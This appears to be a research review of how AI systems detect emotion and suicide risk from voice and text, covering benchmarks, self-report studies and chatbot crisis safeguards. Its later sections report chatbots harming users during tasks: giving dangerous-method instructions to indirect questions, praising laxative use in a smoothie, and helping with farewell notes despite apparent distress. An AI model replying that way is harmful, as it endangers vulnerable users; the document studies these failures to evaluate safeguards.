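| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.54 |

These are low scores. Some of the errors are confusions between similar emotions, such as joy and excitement, so merging the 28 labels into seven broad groups raises all the scores. Even then, no score is much above 0.5, so many of the errors are between quite different emotions. The language models' lead comes entirely from recall. They tended to select more emotions per post, and their precision was no better than that of people who resembled the author. They also agreed with one another more than the human annotators did, but they could all be making the same mistakes.

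Annotators who shared the author's demographics did slightly better, with an average individual F1 of 0.30, compared with 0.28 for dissimilar annotators. The difference was statistically significant and fits the own-culture advantage that meta-analyses have found for faces and voices. Li and colleagues did not have enough posts to tell whether age, gender or race mattered most. Telling the language models the author's age group, gender and race barely changed their scores. A company that recruits annotators who resemble its users should therefore expect slightly better labels, but most of the errors will remain.

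The posts that everyone got right usually stated the emotion outright, with words like "happy" or "thank you". The misses included a cheerful post introducing a pet dove named Toki, which its author had labelled with love, excitement and optimism. Other authors chose "neutral" for posts that seemed very emotional.

The people who wrote the posts reported the emotions they believed their posts expressed, so the study tests whether readers can identify the emotion a writer meant to express, not the one the writer felt. The study also used GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, two versions of Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old models.

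### Felt and expressed emotion, measured separately

*Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception* (Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger, 2026), a larger study, addresses the first limitation. It collected 7,200 posts that combined text and images, and asked the people who wrote them what they had felt during the event behind the post and what the post expressed. The main emotion felt differed from the main emotion expressed in about 10% of cases. On those posts, F1 for the expressed emotion was 0.25 lower than on the whole test set for readers, and 0.21 lower for a model trained on the writers' own labels. Writers often left out negative emotions they had felt but rarely added new ones, so a system that looks for distress in posts may miss it.

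The study also found that readers agreed with each other more than with the post's author. Three readers labelled each of 1,440 posts. Pairs of readers matched each other with a macro-F1 of 0.57, but individual readers matched the author with only 0.47. For joy, the figures were 0.82 and 0.58. A majority vote of the three readers raised the match with the author by just 0.01. The vote should have helped more if the readers' errors were independent and random, which suggests that they tended to make the same errors.

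Readers made many of their errors because they didn't know what had happened. Bagdon and colleagues asked readers to describe the event behind each post, then sorted the posts by how closely these descriptions matched the author's. Readers' F1 was 0.34 in the quarter of posts with the worst match and 0.61 in the quarter with the best. A model's F1 also rose, from 0.51 to 0.60, when it received the author's description of the event instead of the post's text.

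Newer models do somewhat better than human observers, at least for negative emotions. In *CAREBench*, Sun, Gross and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on short accounts of real events, using the narrators' own labels as the correct answers. For negative emotions, the two models had macro-F1 scores of 0.50 and 0.51, against 0.45 for the observers. For positive emotions, the models were level or slightly ahead on the same measure, but the observers were clearly better when the researchers scored each story separately. These accounts are longer than most posts and the label set is different, so the scores can't be compared directly with Li's.

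When Sun and colleagues added the narrator's explanation of how they saw the event, most models identified more of the correct emotions. When they instead added an explanation the model had generated, scores for negative emotions fell. This suggests that the models lacked information about the narrator, and that further reasoning about the same text is a poor substitute for asking the narrator.

### Customers who say thank you

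People write posts for an audience but usually talk to a chatbot alone. The closest comparison comes from customer service. For *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz*, Labat, Demeester and Hoste (2025) recruited 179 Dutch speakers, who each played a customer in 12 written chats, producing 2,148 dialogues. Participants were told they were talking to automated agents, but students typed the replies and steered each chat towards a positive, neutral or negative ending. Afterwards, participants labelled their own messages from the first chat, which gave 838 messages to compare with the judgements of three outside annotators.

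The comparison used Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, as kappa does, and also allows several labels per message. The annotators agreed with one another at 0.61, but their average agreement with the participants was only 0.21.

For example, annotators agreed with each other most on gratitude, at 0.96, presumably because grateful customers write "thank you". But customers who are only being polite write it too. Of the messages that a participant or an annotator marked as grateful, 56% had the label only from the annotator and 28% had it from both, so the annotators may have been measuring politeness. Fear, which matters more for a safeguard, showed the opposite pattern. Only the participant reported it in over 70% of cases, although fear was rare in these chats.

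The set-up may explain some of this gap. The participants had no training in the labels, were acting out scenarios, and labelled the first chat only after finishing all 12, which took about an hour and a half. The annotators were trained, and two of them had previously played the automated agent. The alpha of 0.21 therefore probably underestimates agreement, but tiredness among participants does not easily explain the gratitude result on its own.

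### The same gap in speech

*What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) trained models on observers' ratings of voices in MSP-Podcast and tested them on speakers' ratings of themselves. The researchers could find only two audio datasets with self-reports on scales such as valence and arousal. In one, MuSE, college students gave short monologues and rated their own state right after each one.

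The researchers measured agreement with the concordance correlation coefficient, which is 1 for identical ratings and about 0 for unrelated ones. An audio model's arousal ratings scored 0.48 against those of outside observers and 0.03 against the speakers' own. The observers' ratings scored −0.04 against the speakers', so a model that reproduced the observers' ratings perfectly would also score −0.04.

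Valence predictions matched the speakers' self-reports better. Models given the transcripts scored around 0.3, and one reached 0.8 on the monologues with the most personal significance to the speaker. The higher score is encouraging for crisis conversations, which are usually about something very important to the person. However, the same language model produced the significance scores, and the researchers checked only a tenth of them by hand, for obvious errors. The safest conclusion is that the words of a personal account carry some information about how bad the speaker feels, while the sound of the voice carries very little about how agitated they feel.

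### What self-reports can't settle

People's labels for their own emotions may be wrong. Li and colleagues judged 9.2% of the labels that writers gave their own posts to be spurious, meaning that nothing in the post could reasonably justify them. They kept those labels because outsiders cannot verify what a writer felt. Bagdon and colleagues warn that people may misremember an event or report the feelings they think they ought to have had.

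In IEMOCAP, the other dataset that El-Tawil and colleagues used, speakers rated themselves after watching their own recordings. Their ratings matched the observers' much more closely (0.56 for arousal and 0.78 for valence) than in MuSE. El-Tawil and colleagues think the delay is the likely reason. A speaker who watches the recording is partly an observer. But IEMOCAP's speakers were also acting, and actors try to make their emotions visible, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the delay or the acting explains the closer match.

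A disagreement between an author and an annotator shows that their labels measure different things, but it doesn't prove the annotator wrong in that case. A company therefore can't use one label as evidence for the other without checking.

### Datasets that don't match their purpose

Speech researchers have rarely made that check. In *Unrequited Emotions*, Wong, Talat and colleagues (2026) coded 88 papers on speech emotion recognition, published up to 2024, for their stated purpose and data. Of these papers, 63.64% used at least one of the same six datasets, and 35.23% used no others. Four of the six datasets consist of acted speech. IEMOCAP alone appeared in 40.91% of the papers. It has only six annotators, compared with 12,913 for the training portion of MSP-Podcast (*More Similar than Dissimilar*, 2025).

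The papers' choice of data had little to do with their stated purpose. The most common aim was to make voice assistants and other systems respond better to people, but none of the six datasets was built for that. Sixteen papers gave healthcare, nearly always mental health, as a motivation, and eleven of those tested their models on speech that was almost entirely acted. Wong and colleagues point out that these applications depend on knowing the speaker's true state, while outside annotators label how they perceive the speaker.

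Wong and colleagues acknowledge a reasonable defence of this practice: shared datasets let researchers compare methods, and research need not look like the finished product. The practice becomes a problem when a company treats a score from such a dataset as evidence that its product can identify users in distress.

Third-party labels are appropriate for measuring listeners' impressions, such as whether call centre staff sound rude. They also suit crisis disclosures, where annotators judge what a message states rather than what its writer feels.

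## How voice models score emotion and how accurate they are

Nearly all voice models learn from emotion labels assigned by people other than the speaker, so at best they predict how the speaker sounds to others, and they do this with only moderate accuracy. On natural speech, the leading systems pick the wrong emotion category more often than the right one, though they are better at rating how pleasant or agitated a voice sounds.

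### From waveform to score

A microphone turns speech into a waveform, a list of air-pressure readings, typically 16,000 per second. Older systems calculate a chosen set of measurements from it: pitch, which depends on how fast the vocal folds vibrate; loudness, which depends on the energy in the signal; timing, which covers speech rate and pause length; and voice quality, which covers traits such as breathiness and roughness. A program takes these measurements over slices a few hundredths of a second long, summarises them for the whole sentence (the average pitch and its range, for example) and passes the summary to a classifier. This method's weakness is that very different states can produce the same measurements. For example, someone who is terrified and someone calling a dog may both have a high, loud, fast voice.

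Most current systems start with a pretrained speech encoder, a large neural network that turns each slice of sound into a list of about a thousand numbers. WavLM and HuBERT, two widely used encoders, learned from unlabelled recordings by predicting hidden stretches, and Whisper learned by transcribing speech. None of the three was trained specifically to recognise emotion, but their numbers preserve much of the pitch, rhythm and wording, and a smaller network can learn which patterns go with which emotion labels.

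Many systems also use the words. Chatzichristodoulou, Kosmopoulou and colleagues (2025), in *MEDUSA*, describe a system that works like this:

1. Speech encoders process the recording.
2. Whisper writes a transcript, and a text encoder turns the transcript into numbers too.
3. Further layers combine the streams at several depths. This is called fusion.
4. The network gives a probability for each of eight emotions and also estimates valence, arousal and dominance.
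5. Fourteen such networks, each with two or three encoders, make their own predictions, and a small final model learns how much weight to give each one.

The networks learn from the share of annotators' votes each emotion received. If two people heard happiness and one heard neutral speech, the target is two-thirds happiness and one-third neutral. When the team trained on only the most common label, macro-F1 fell by about 8% on average, the largest loss from changing any one component. Disagreement between listeners evidently contains useful information that is lost when only the majority label is kept.

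Adding the transcript helps only slightly. In *Developing a Top-tier Framework in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge for Categorized Emotion Prediction*, Feng, Lertpetchpun and colleagues added it to a system built on Whisper, and macro-F1 rose from 0.383 to 0.402. The gain may be small partly because a speech encoder already picks up some of the words, especially one trained to transcribe. An "audio-only" score therefore reflects some of the words as well as the tone of voice.

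### How to score the scales

A model that outputs valence or arousal gives a number, here from 1 to 7, so researchers can't count right and wrong answers. They use the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC), which compares the model's ratings *x* with the annotators' average ratings *y*:

*CCC = 2ρσₓσᵧ ÷ (σₓ² + σᵧ² + (μₓ − μᵧ)²)*

Here ρ is the ordinary correlation, σ is the standard deviation (how spread out the ratings are) and μ is the mean. Correlation measures only how closely the two sets of ratings follow a straight line. CCC also falls when the model's ratings are too high, too low or too bunched together. Suppose both sets have a standard deviation of 1 and the model is always exactly one point too high. The correlation is 1, but CCC is 2 ÷ (1 + 1 + 1), or 0.67. If the correlation is still 1 and the means match, but the model's ratings are half as spread out, CCC is 0.8.

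A CCC of 0.6 is a fairly loose match. If the model's scores and the ratings have equal means and spreads, the model's typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is about 0.9 standard deviations. Giving every clip the average rating would produce an error of 1 standard deviation.

A speaker's words help more with scoring valence than with the other scales. *Developing a High-performance Framework for Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge* (Lertpetchpun, Feng and colleagues, 2025) reports that adding a text encoder to WavLM raised the CCC for valence from 0.700 to 0.733 and for arousal from 0.653 to 0.669. This makes sense because people can shout with joy or with rage, and their words usually show which.

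### The Interspeech 2025 challenge

The best public comparison of voice models comes from a 2025 competition at Interspeech, a speech technology conference. The organisers, Naini, Goncalves and colleagues (2025), describe it in *The Interspeech 2025 Challenge on Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions*. The 93 research teams that entered received 84,260 training clips and 31,961 development clips from the MSP-Podcast collection, then submitted predictions for 3,200 test clips whose labels the organisers kept secret. The test set had 400 clips for each of eight categories: anger, happiness, sadness, fear, surprise, contempt, disgust and neutral. Teams could predict the category, the three scales, or both.

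| Task | Measure | Baseline | Winner |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Eight categories | Macro-F1 | 0.329 | 0.432 |
| Valence, arousal and dominance | Average CCC | 0.580 | 0.608 |

MEDUSA won the category task with an accuracy of 43.2%, or roughly 1,380 of the 3,200 clips, where random guessing would get 400. Feng and colleagues scored above 0.40 with a single system and above 0.41 with three combined, so MEDUSA's fourteen networks gave it only a small advantage. Measuring pitch explicitly didn't produce a large gain either. *Enhancing Speech Emotion Recognition with Graph-Based Multimodal Fusion and Prosodic Features* (2025) added pitch features to speech and text encoders and reached 0.398. The baseline figure for the category task comes from *Speech Emotion Recognition on Naturalistic Conditions Challenge balanced (test)*, a page on the benchmark-results site Wizwand.

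Lertpetchpun and colleagues won the task on the scales by averaging two systems. Dominance was the hardest scale, with a CCC of 0.50, while the other two scored between 0.64 and 0.68. Liu, Gu and colleagues came third with an average CCC of 0.596, without using transcripts (*Interactive Fusion of Multi-View Speech Embeddings via Pretrained Large-Scale Speech Models*).

These results improve on the previous edition of the challenge, in which the top team reached a macro-F1 of only about 0.35 on categories and no team exceeded a CCC of 0.533 on the scales. But the test was also easier than ordinary use in two ways. It left out clips whose annotators could not agree on an emotion, although such clips made up about 19% of the training data. It also included equal numbers of each emotion. In an ordinary conversation, where neutral speech is common and fear is rare, a much larger share of the "fear"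 labels would be false.

### Which emotions get confused

The leading teams in classifying emotion categories published overall scores without showing which emotions their systems mistook for which. Errors are likely for emotions with few training clips. Neutral speech had 29,243 clips, while fear and surprise had 1,120 each. For the four rarest emotions (fear, surprise, disgust and contempt), the best combination that Feng and colleagues tried had an average precision of only 0.33. Average precision summarises precision over all possible thresholds.

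Contempt and disgust are especially hard to separate. In *The MSP-Podcast Corpus* (2025), the two have almost the same average valence and arousal, so a model could rate both scales perfectly and still assign the wrong label. Clips within a single category also vary widely. "Anger" includes both hot and cold anger, and cold anger may sound calm.

Macro-F1 gives similar weight to confusing contempt with disgust and confusing fear with neutral, but only the second mistake matters much for a safeguard.

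### What changed in 2026

By March 2026, ABHINAYA, a system that uses speech and text, had reached 0.440 on the challenge's test set, according to Wizwand. That beats MEDUSA by less than one percentage point, about the size of the statistical uncertainty on 3,200 clips.

*Audio System One Model* (Bellver-Soler, Martín-Fernández and colleagues, October 2026) points to the same plateau. The study compared 14 systems on 3,113 clips from the development set of a newer version of MSP-Podcast. The team's own small model takes plain-text questions, such as "which emotion is heard?", and returns a probability for each answer. It scored a macro-F1 of 0.383 from audio alone, and an earlier version with a transcript scored 0.402. The network used as MEDUSA's building block scored 0.400.

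On the scales, the new model reached 0.674 for arousal, 0.735 for valence and 0.584 for dominance, an average of 0.66. In 2025, Lertpetchpun and colleagues reached 0.685 on development clips but only 0.608 on the secret test. Development clips seem to be easier, and researchers also use them to choose between versions of a model, so 0.66 may not be a clear advance on 0.608. Bellver-Soler and colleagues' real improvement is in speed, as their model answers 20 questions about a clip in 13 milliseconds.

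### Are people any better?

People also disagree about these clips. *The MSP-Podcast Corpus* reports a kappa of 0.51 between annotators choosing an emotion category on the challenge's test set. Agreement was lower on the collection's other two test sets, with kappas of 0.41 and 0.29.

With eight equally common emotions, chance agreement is 0.125, so MEDUSA's accuracy of 0.432 gives a kappa of (0.432 − 0.125) ÷ 0.875, or 0.35. The machine therefore agrees with the annotators' consensus less than the annotators agree with each other. The comparison also favors the machine, because a consensus is steadier than one person's opinion and should be easier to match.

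The gap looks smaller on the scales. The annotators' agreement on the test set (Krippendorff's alpha) was about 0.6 for each scale, close to the winning CCC of 0.608. The model again had the easier target, since it was scored against an average of at least five ratings.

Better models can't remove this disagreement, and clips with a lot of it may have no correct label. *Learning from Annotation Uncertainty* (2026) measured the disagreement for every clip on a scale from 0, where all annotators agree, to 1, where their answers spread evenly over nine categories. Depending on the part of the collection, 20% to 34% of clips scored above 0.6. Five people giving four different answers would score about 0.6.

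### Why acted speech gives higher scores

Models score much higher on acted speech, partly because people agree more about which emotion the recordings express. In *EmoTale* (2025), a collection of acted Danish speech, two annotators' labels matched each other and the intended emotion with kappas between 0.71 and 0.85. The actors were trying to make each emotion clear, and the annotators didn't have to label sentences that mixed emotions such as amusement and annoyance.

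Sometimes the script also reveals the emotion. *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (Jing and Laban, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-audio, a language model that accepts recordings. On eNTERFACE, a collection of sentences written to express one of six emotions ("Aaaaah a cockroach!!!"), the model was right up to 91% of the time with audio and 81% to 85% of the time from the transcript alone. On dialogue from the television series *Friends*, which is also acted but has lines that don't make the emotion obvious, its accuracy with audio was 54% to 58%.

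A third cause is that developers often train and test on the same collections. Bellver-Soler and colleagues tested an existing classifier, emotion2vec+, on 21 collections, most of them acted. It averaged a macro-F1 of 0.667, far above every other system, but it had been trained on a benchmark that includes 17 of the 21. On the natural podcast clips it scored 0.235, so quoting the first figure for a product that listens to ordinary callers would badly mislead customers.

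### Do audio language models hear tone or read the words?

Voice assistants increasingly run on language models that take in audio directly. Most of the evidence suggests that these models rely on the words and make limited use of the voice, although in principle they can detect when someone sobs while saying "I'm fine."

*Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) used 7,939 questions to separate the effects of words and tone. In one part, actors spoke neutral sentences such as "It's eleven o'clock" with different emotions, so only the tone could reveal the answer. Five audio models scored between 16.5% and 34.9%, where random guessing would score 12.5%. Their most common error was to answer "neutral", which matched the words. When the researchers also supplied a written transcript, Qwen2.5-Omni fell from 34.0% to 19.8%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from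 34.9% to 41.7%, so a stronger model could make some use of both words and tone.

The models did even worse on laughs, sighs and other sounds without words, scoring 16% to 23%, when always giving the most common answer would have scored 33%. Human listeners tend to understand these sounds best, even across cultures. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the tested models, scored 26% on the neutral sentences and 18% on the wordless sounds. Google's Affective Dialog option runs on a model of that name, though the version Google tunes for live conversation may perform differently.

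Bellver-Soler and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by removing the audio. The best of six audio language models that had no extra training scored 0.311 on the podcast clips and 0.261, or 84% as much, when given only a transcript. On 17 collections where the words carry no emotion, the best of these models scored 0.281, against 0.419 for the researchers' much smaller specialist model. On four collections where the words do reveal the emotion, the language models scored higher. All six also gave probabilities further from the listeners' votes than a fixed guess based on how common each emotion is, which is a serious problem for any system that acts when a probability passes a threshold. All six were fairly small, and larger commercial models may do better.

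Other experiments put speech and text in conflict. Billa (2026), in *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen*, played recordings alongside transcripts with one altered fact, such as "five cats" for a spoken "three cats", and told the models to trust the audio. Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the false transcript 16.6% of the time and GPT-4o 23.2%. When the researcher replaced the recording with an accurate transcript, so that both sources were text, those rates fell to 1.6% and 0.9%. Of two open models, one followed the false text in about half of cases and the other in almost two-thirds. *Who Wins the Conflict?* (2026) also found a strong bias toward text, using material based on Billa's. These experiments tested facts rather than emotion, but they show that a model can understand a recording well (Gemini answered 97% of the questions correctly from audio alone) and still follow conflicting text.

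Jing and Laban studied naturally occurring conflicts between a speaker's words and voice. They used a dictionary of emotional ratings to score the words of each utterance for valence, arousal and dominance, and an audio model to score the voice on the same scales. They then calculated a conflict score from the distance between the two. When GPT-audio had the audio, it made more mistakes on utterances with higher conflict scores in all three collections (scripted sentences, *Friends* dialogue and spontaneous online monologues). For each standard deviation of extra conflict, the odds of an error rose by a factor of 1.15 to 1.25. An error rate of 42%, for example, would rise to between 45% and 48%.

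This effect is modest and not very robust. It disappeared for *Friends* when the researchers used a different audio model to compute the conflict score, and for the monologues when they counted as errors the clips that GPT-audio declined to label. If GPT-audio ignored the voice, conflict would hurt its accuracy no more with the audio than without it, but its errors consistently rose with conflict only when it had the audio. The researchers infer that the model detects the tone but combines it poorly with the words.

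The raw scores fit this reading. Adding audio improved GPT-audio's accuracy on the scripted sentences but lowered it on the *Friends* dialogue, from about 60% to between 54% and 58%. Yet in almost a quarter of the conflicting *Friends* lines, the voice carried the right emotion and the words were misleading. A person in crisis may well speak ordinary words in an alarming voice, and audio models should have their greatest advantage over text models in such cases.

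### Noise, microphones, illness and unfamiliar data

The "natural" speech in these tests is still fairly clean, because it has been screened in ways that audio from a phone on a kitchen counter is not. *The MSP-Podcast Corpus* excludes any segment with a signal-to-noise ratio below 15 decibels, so the speech has at least about 32 times the power of the background noise. It also excludes overlapping speakers and most music, and a person listened to every selected clip before annotation.

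Noise masks the softer parts of the voice. Liu and colleagues point out that it also garbles the automatic transcript, which is why they left the transcript out. *Modeling speech emotion with label variance and analyzing performance across speakers* (2025) tests the effect of noise by mixing it into clean recordings at signal-to-noise ratios of 15 and 5 decibels. At 5 decibels, speech has only about three times the power of the noise. Such tests are useful but incomplete, because people in a loud room also raise their voices, and a model may misclassify the effort as agitation.

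Microphones and illness create a similar ambiguity. A cheap headset or a phone line can remove frequencies that carry voice quality, and a sore throat can make a contented person sound rough and flat. The winning challenge teams did not report results by microphone or by the speaker's health, so we can't tell from their scores how often a model would mistake a cold for sadness.

Bellver-Soler and colleagues' model averaged a macro-F1 of 0.433 on 21 collections of recordings it had not been trained on, where chance was 0.172. Its training data were podcasts and two acted collections, one English and one Italian. In a comparable version, removing the acted collections lowered the average on unseen data from 0.440 to 0.362. Variety in the training data therefore matters a good deal, and a developer can't assume that a model will score as well on helpline calls as it does on podcasts. Testing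 it on recordings from the actual service is a sensible check.

### Voice screening for depression

Some researchers try to detect depression from voice. Depression is better defined than a passing emotion because clinicians have criteria for it, and researchers can compare a model's output with a questionnaire or a clinical interview instead of a stranger's impression. They usually report sensitivity (the medical term for recall) and specificity.

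The widely used dataset DAIC-WOZ contains English-language interviews conducted by a virtual interviewer that a hidden person controls. The participants also filled in the PHQ-8, an eight-question survey about recent depression symptoms. Their answers are first-party labels, though a high score is not a diagnosis. Emotion researchers use the dataset too. *Acoustic and Semantic Modeling of Emotion in Spoken Language* (2026) uses it to test whether encoders trained on emotional speech also help detect depression.

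*Word-Aligned Prosody Reflects Speaker Differences More Than Depression or PTSD Severity* (2026) uses a small dataset of 189 participants, 56 of whom are labeled as depressed. If a model found 42 of those 56, its sensitivity would be 0.75, but with so few cases the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 to 0.85. Depression is also far more common in this group than in the general public. If the model's specificity were also 0.75, 56% of the people it flagged in this group would have the depression label. If only 8% of the people screened were depressed, about one flag in five would be correct.

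The study's main finding is that the melody and rhythm of speech vary more between speakers than with the severity of depression. Some people always speak slowly and in a low monotone, so a model can't determine from one recording of a stranger whether flat speech is a symptom or a habit. Comparing a person with their own earlier recordings is more promising, but it would require storing recordings of people's voices over time. It would also still detect a condition that can last for months rather than immediate danger.

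## How text models detect distress and crisis

Text systems mostly look for statements that the user is in danger, which are more definite than a mood. Many people in danger say so, and models now recognise explicit statements of suicidal intent very well. They do worse when the danger is only implied, and their success with explicit statements is weak evidence that they can tell how a user feels.

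### Three designs

The simplest design is a small classifier that scores each message separately. It converts the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that are similar for sentences with similar meanings. During training, it learns which values go with messages that people have labelled as risky. ROOST's *Mila's Suicide Prevention Guardrail* describes a public example that checks a chatbot's replies rather than the user's messages. Its makers tuned it for high recall and kept it small enough to run quickly. *MHDash* (2026) reports that training examples come mostly from social media, including Reddit posts that experts graded for suicide risk. People may word things differently when they type to a chatbot in private.

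A second design gives a general-purpose language model a written list of categories with definitions. For example, the prompt published in *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2025) defines six types of crisis, gives examples of each, and tells the model to choose the one label that fits best, or "no crisis", and briefly explain the choice. A company can change what counts as a crisis by editing the prompt, without relabelling thousands of messages. But a large model is slower and more expensive to run on everything users type.

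The third design carries information forward, as OpenAI's safety summaries do. Each summary is a note on earlier warning signs, which ChatGPT receives along with any later request that seems relevant. Mental health experts advised OpenAI on when to create a summary, how much earlier context to include and how long the model should take it into account.

Companies can combine these designs. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, uses the first two in sequence. An embedding classifier flags messages that might indicate suicide or self-harm, and a slower language model then checks them to remove false alarms. If the second model confirms the risk, Ash shows a banner with crisis services and monitors its own replies more strictly for up to five turns.

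### The same five messages in each design

Consider these invented messages:

1. "I'm going to kill myself tonight."
2. "How do I sign my dog over to a new owner for good by Friday?"
3. "If this printer jams again I'm going to kill myself."
4. "Write the goodbye letter my character leaves before she ends her life."
5. "My friend says she wants to die. What should I do?"

Suppose the person asking about the dog had written two weeks earlier that everyone would be better off without them. The table shows how each design would probably treat the messages, based on inferences from how the designs work rather than on test results.

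| Message | Small classifier | Model with a taxonomy | System with earlier risk notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of intent | Flag | Suicidal ideation | Flag, with or without a note |
| Dog | No flag | No crisis | Possible flag, because of the note |
| Printer | Possible false flag | No crisis | No flag, unless a note makes the joke look serious |
| Novelist | Probable flag | No crisis | Depends on whether a note records a novel or the user's own suicidal thoughts |
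| Worried friend | Probable flag | No crisis for the user | No flag, unless a note records that the user is also at risk |

The dog question is the hardest to classify because nothing in it is alarming. A better classifier would not help if it received only that sentence. The printer joke is easier because, with enough examples, a model can learn that people rarely mean such remarks literally.

Whether the novelist's and the friend's messages should be flagged depends on what the company wants to detect. The taxonomy's definition of suicidal ideation begins with "The user expresses thoughts about wanting to die", so flagging either message would be an error. Anthropic deliberately shows its banner for fiction about suicide, so its system would be correct to flag the novelist's request. Precision figures from the two systems would therefore not be comparable, even on identical messages.

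People can also disclose distress through fiction. Sarah Schwettmann, chief scientist of Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, told the news site Axios that a friend had shared fiction with her about their own suicide. Claude had been writing it, and it included a prediction of how Schwettmann might react (*Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk*, 2026). A rule that exempts fiction would miss cases like this one, but flagging all fiction would show crisis banners to many novelists.

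### How well models apply a written taxonomy

Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues tested the second design on messages from 12 public datasets, which included counselling transcripts, support forums and synthetic conversations. They sampled 2,252 messages from a total of 239,606. The six crisis categories were violent thoughts, risk-taking behaviours, suicidal ideation, self-harm, anxiety crises, and substance abuse or withdrawal.

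Four experts and three language models each labelled 206 of the messages. The experts' average kappa with one another was 0.55. The models' average kappa with the experts was 0.65 for GPT-4o mini, 0.63 for GPT-5 nano and 0.58 for Llama 4 Scout, so all three agreed with the experts at least as well as the experts agreed with one another. That is a good result for small, inexpensive models, one of which dates from July 2024. The experts' kappa with one another also shows that trained people often disagree about which crisis, if any, a message reveals.

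GPT-4o mini then labelled the other 2,046 messages three times, with nearly identical results. Those labels could still be wrong, and no expert labelled this larger set, so the evidence on detection comes from the 206 messages. The journal version, *Between Help and Harm* (2026), reports how often one rater chose a crisis category and another chose "no crisis" for the same message. The study does not report detection accuracy for each category.

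| First rater's label | Second rater chose "no crisis": two experts | Second rater chose "no crisis": GPT-4o mini and an expert |
|---|---:|---:|
| Anxiety crisis | 50% | 42% |
| Risk-taking behaviours | 36% | 52% |
| The other four categories | Very low | Very low |

Experts therefore usually agreed that a message expressed suicidal thoughts, but when one saw an anxiety crisis, half the time another saw no crisis. The risk-taking figures are weak evidence because only 19 messages in the larger set had that label, and a sample of 206 with the same proportion would contain about two.

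The journal version also tested how five models replied to the larger set: the three above, DeepSeek V3.2-Exp and Grok 4 Fast. GPT-4o mini graded the replies and gave the lowest score, "harmful", to between 0.26% (GPT-5 nano) and 2.79% (Grok 4 Fast) of each model's replies. It gave that score to 17.51% of Grok 4 Fast's replies to messages about self-harm.

All five models had trouble with indirect questions, such as requests for facts about dangerous methods. They sometimes answered these neutrally or even gave instructions, although models could label the same messages as signs of a crisis. A model that can recognise a crisis when prompted to look for one may not do so while answering a question, which is a good reason to run detection as a separate step.

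### What a classifier misses in real conversations

Nearly all public tests use simulated users or collected posts. Stamatis and colleagues, most of whom work for Slingshot AI, instead studied 20,000 real conversations between Ash and consenting users. A language model judge screened every conversation four times for suicide and self-harm risk. Clinical psychologists then read the conversations that the judge had flagged but Ash's own classifier system had not.

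| | September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Conversations | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Judge's runs needed for a flag | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 |
| Also flagged by Ash's classifier system | 300 | 156 |
| Missed by the classifier system, risk confirmed | 45 | 35 |
| Not flagged by the classifier system, no risk found | 231 | 33 |

The classifier system missed 80 conversations with real risk. Even if all 456 it caught were real, its recall among the conversations flagged by the judge would be 0.85 (456 ÷ 536), which is mediocre for the part of the system that triggers the banner. However, Ash's chat model, which Slingshot trained separately to respond to risk, gave crisis resources in 77 of the 80. The other three involved self-harm, not suicide, and in one the only sign was the letters "SH" in the user's last message.

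Another user had explained a private code to Ash, with symbols for self-harm and colours for how close they were to acting on the thought. When the user later wrote only in code, the classifier did not trigger because it worked from the current words, which contained nothing explicit. The chat model could use the earlier explanation, so it recognised the code and offered crisis resources.

Stamatis and colleagues report no missed suicide cases in 20,000 conversations, but they acknowledge that their failure rate is a lower bound. The psychologists did not read conversations that the judge had passed as safe. If someone hinted at suicide and both the judge and the classifier missed it, the study would have counted that conversation as a success.

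### Clinicians' role plays and newer models

In May 2026, clinicians role-playing as users found the same weakness with indirect signs. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* described a suicide-risk test based on mPACT, a benchmark from the Seattle company mpathic. Fifty licensed clinicians designed the test's 300 role plays, each 10 to 15 turns long. Clinicians graded how well each model detected the risk, interpreted it and responded, with more weight on severe cases.

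GeekWire named five of the six models tested: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Mistral Medium 3. Claude had the best overall score on suicide risk, and GPT-5.2 was best at avoiding harmful replies. Gemini did well when the signs were obvious but was weaker on early, subtle ones.

All the models did worse on eating disorders. In one role play, a user casually mentioned adding a laxative to a protein smoothie, and the model called it a "smart mom move" and asked for the brand. People often describe disordered eating as discipline or healthy living, so an agreeable chatbot can easily miss it. The user disclosed the dangerous behaviour quite openly, but the model failed to recognise what it meant, which is more a problem of clinical knowledge than of hidden feelings.

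mpathic's *New AI Benchmarking Reveals Leading AI Chatbots* (2026), the company's own announcement, gives rankings and general findings but no recall or precision. It also discloses that mpathic works with several leading AI labs whose models it may have tested. That is a reason for some caution about the rankings, though a company selling to AI labs has little obvious incentive to invent a weakness that all their models share.

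Two other evaluations cover newer models. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Grok 4. A language model played 100 characters who differed in suicide risk and in how readily they disclosed it, including ten at no risk. A second model then graded each conversation by answering up to 35 mostly yes-or-no questions. One of the five grades is for detecting potential risk, but Belli and colleagues warn against using it alone to measure detection accuracy. They designed it to work together with the other grades, such as whether the chatbot asks follow-up questions.

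In a larger study from August 2026, Transluce ran more than 50,000 simulated conversations with 77 model versions, according to Jordan News' *A Concerning Gap in AI Chatbots* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised patterns from real chats to make the simulated users more realistic. Newer models were far less likely than older ones to encourage suicide explicitly, but most still helped too readily with farewell notes or suicide-related stories when the user's distress should have been apparent. Schwettmann told Axios that models "aren't great at detecting that."

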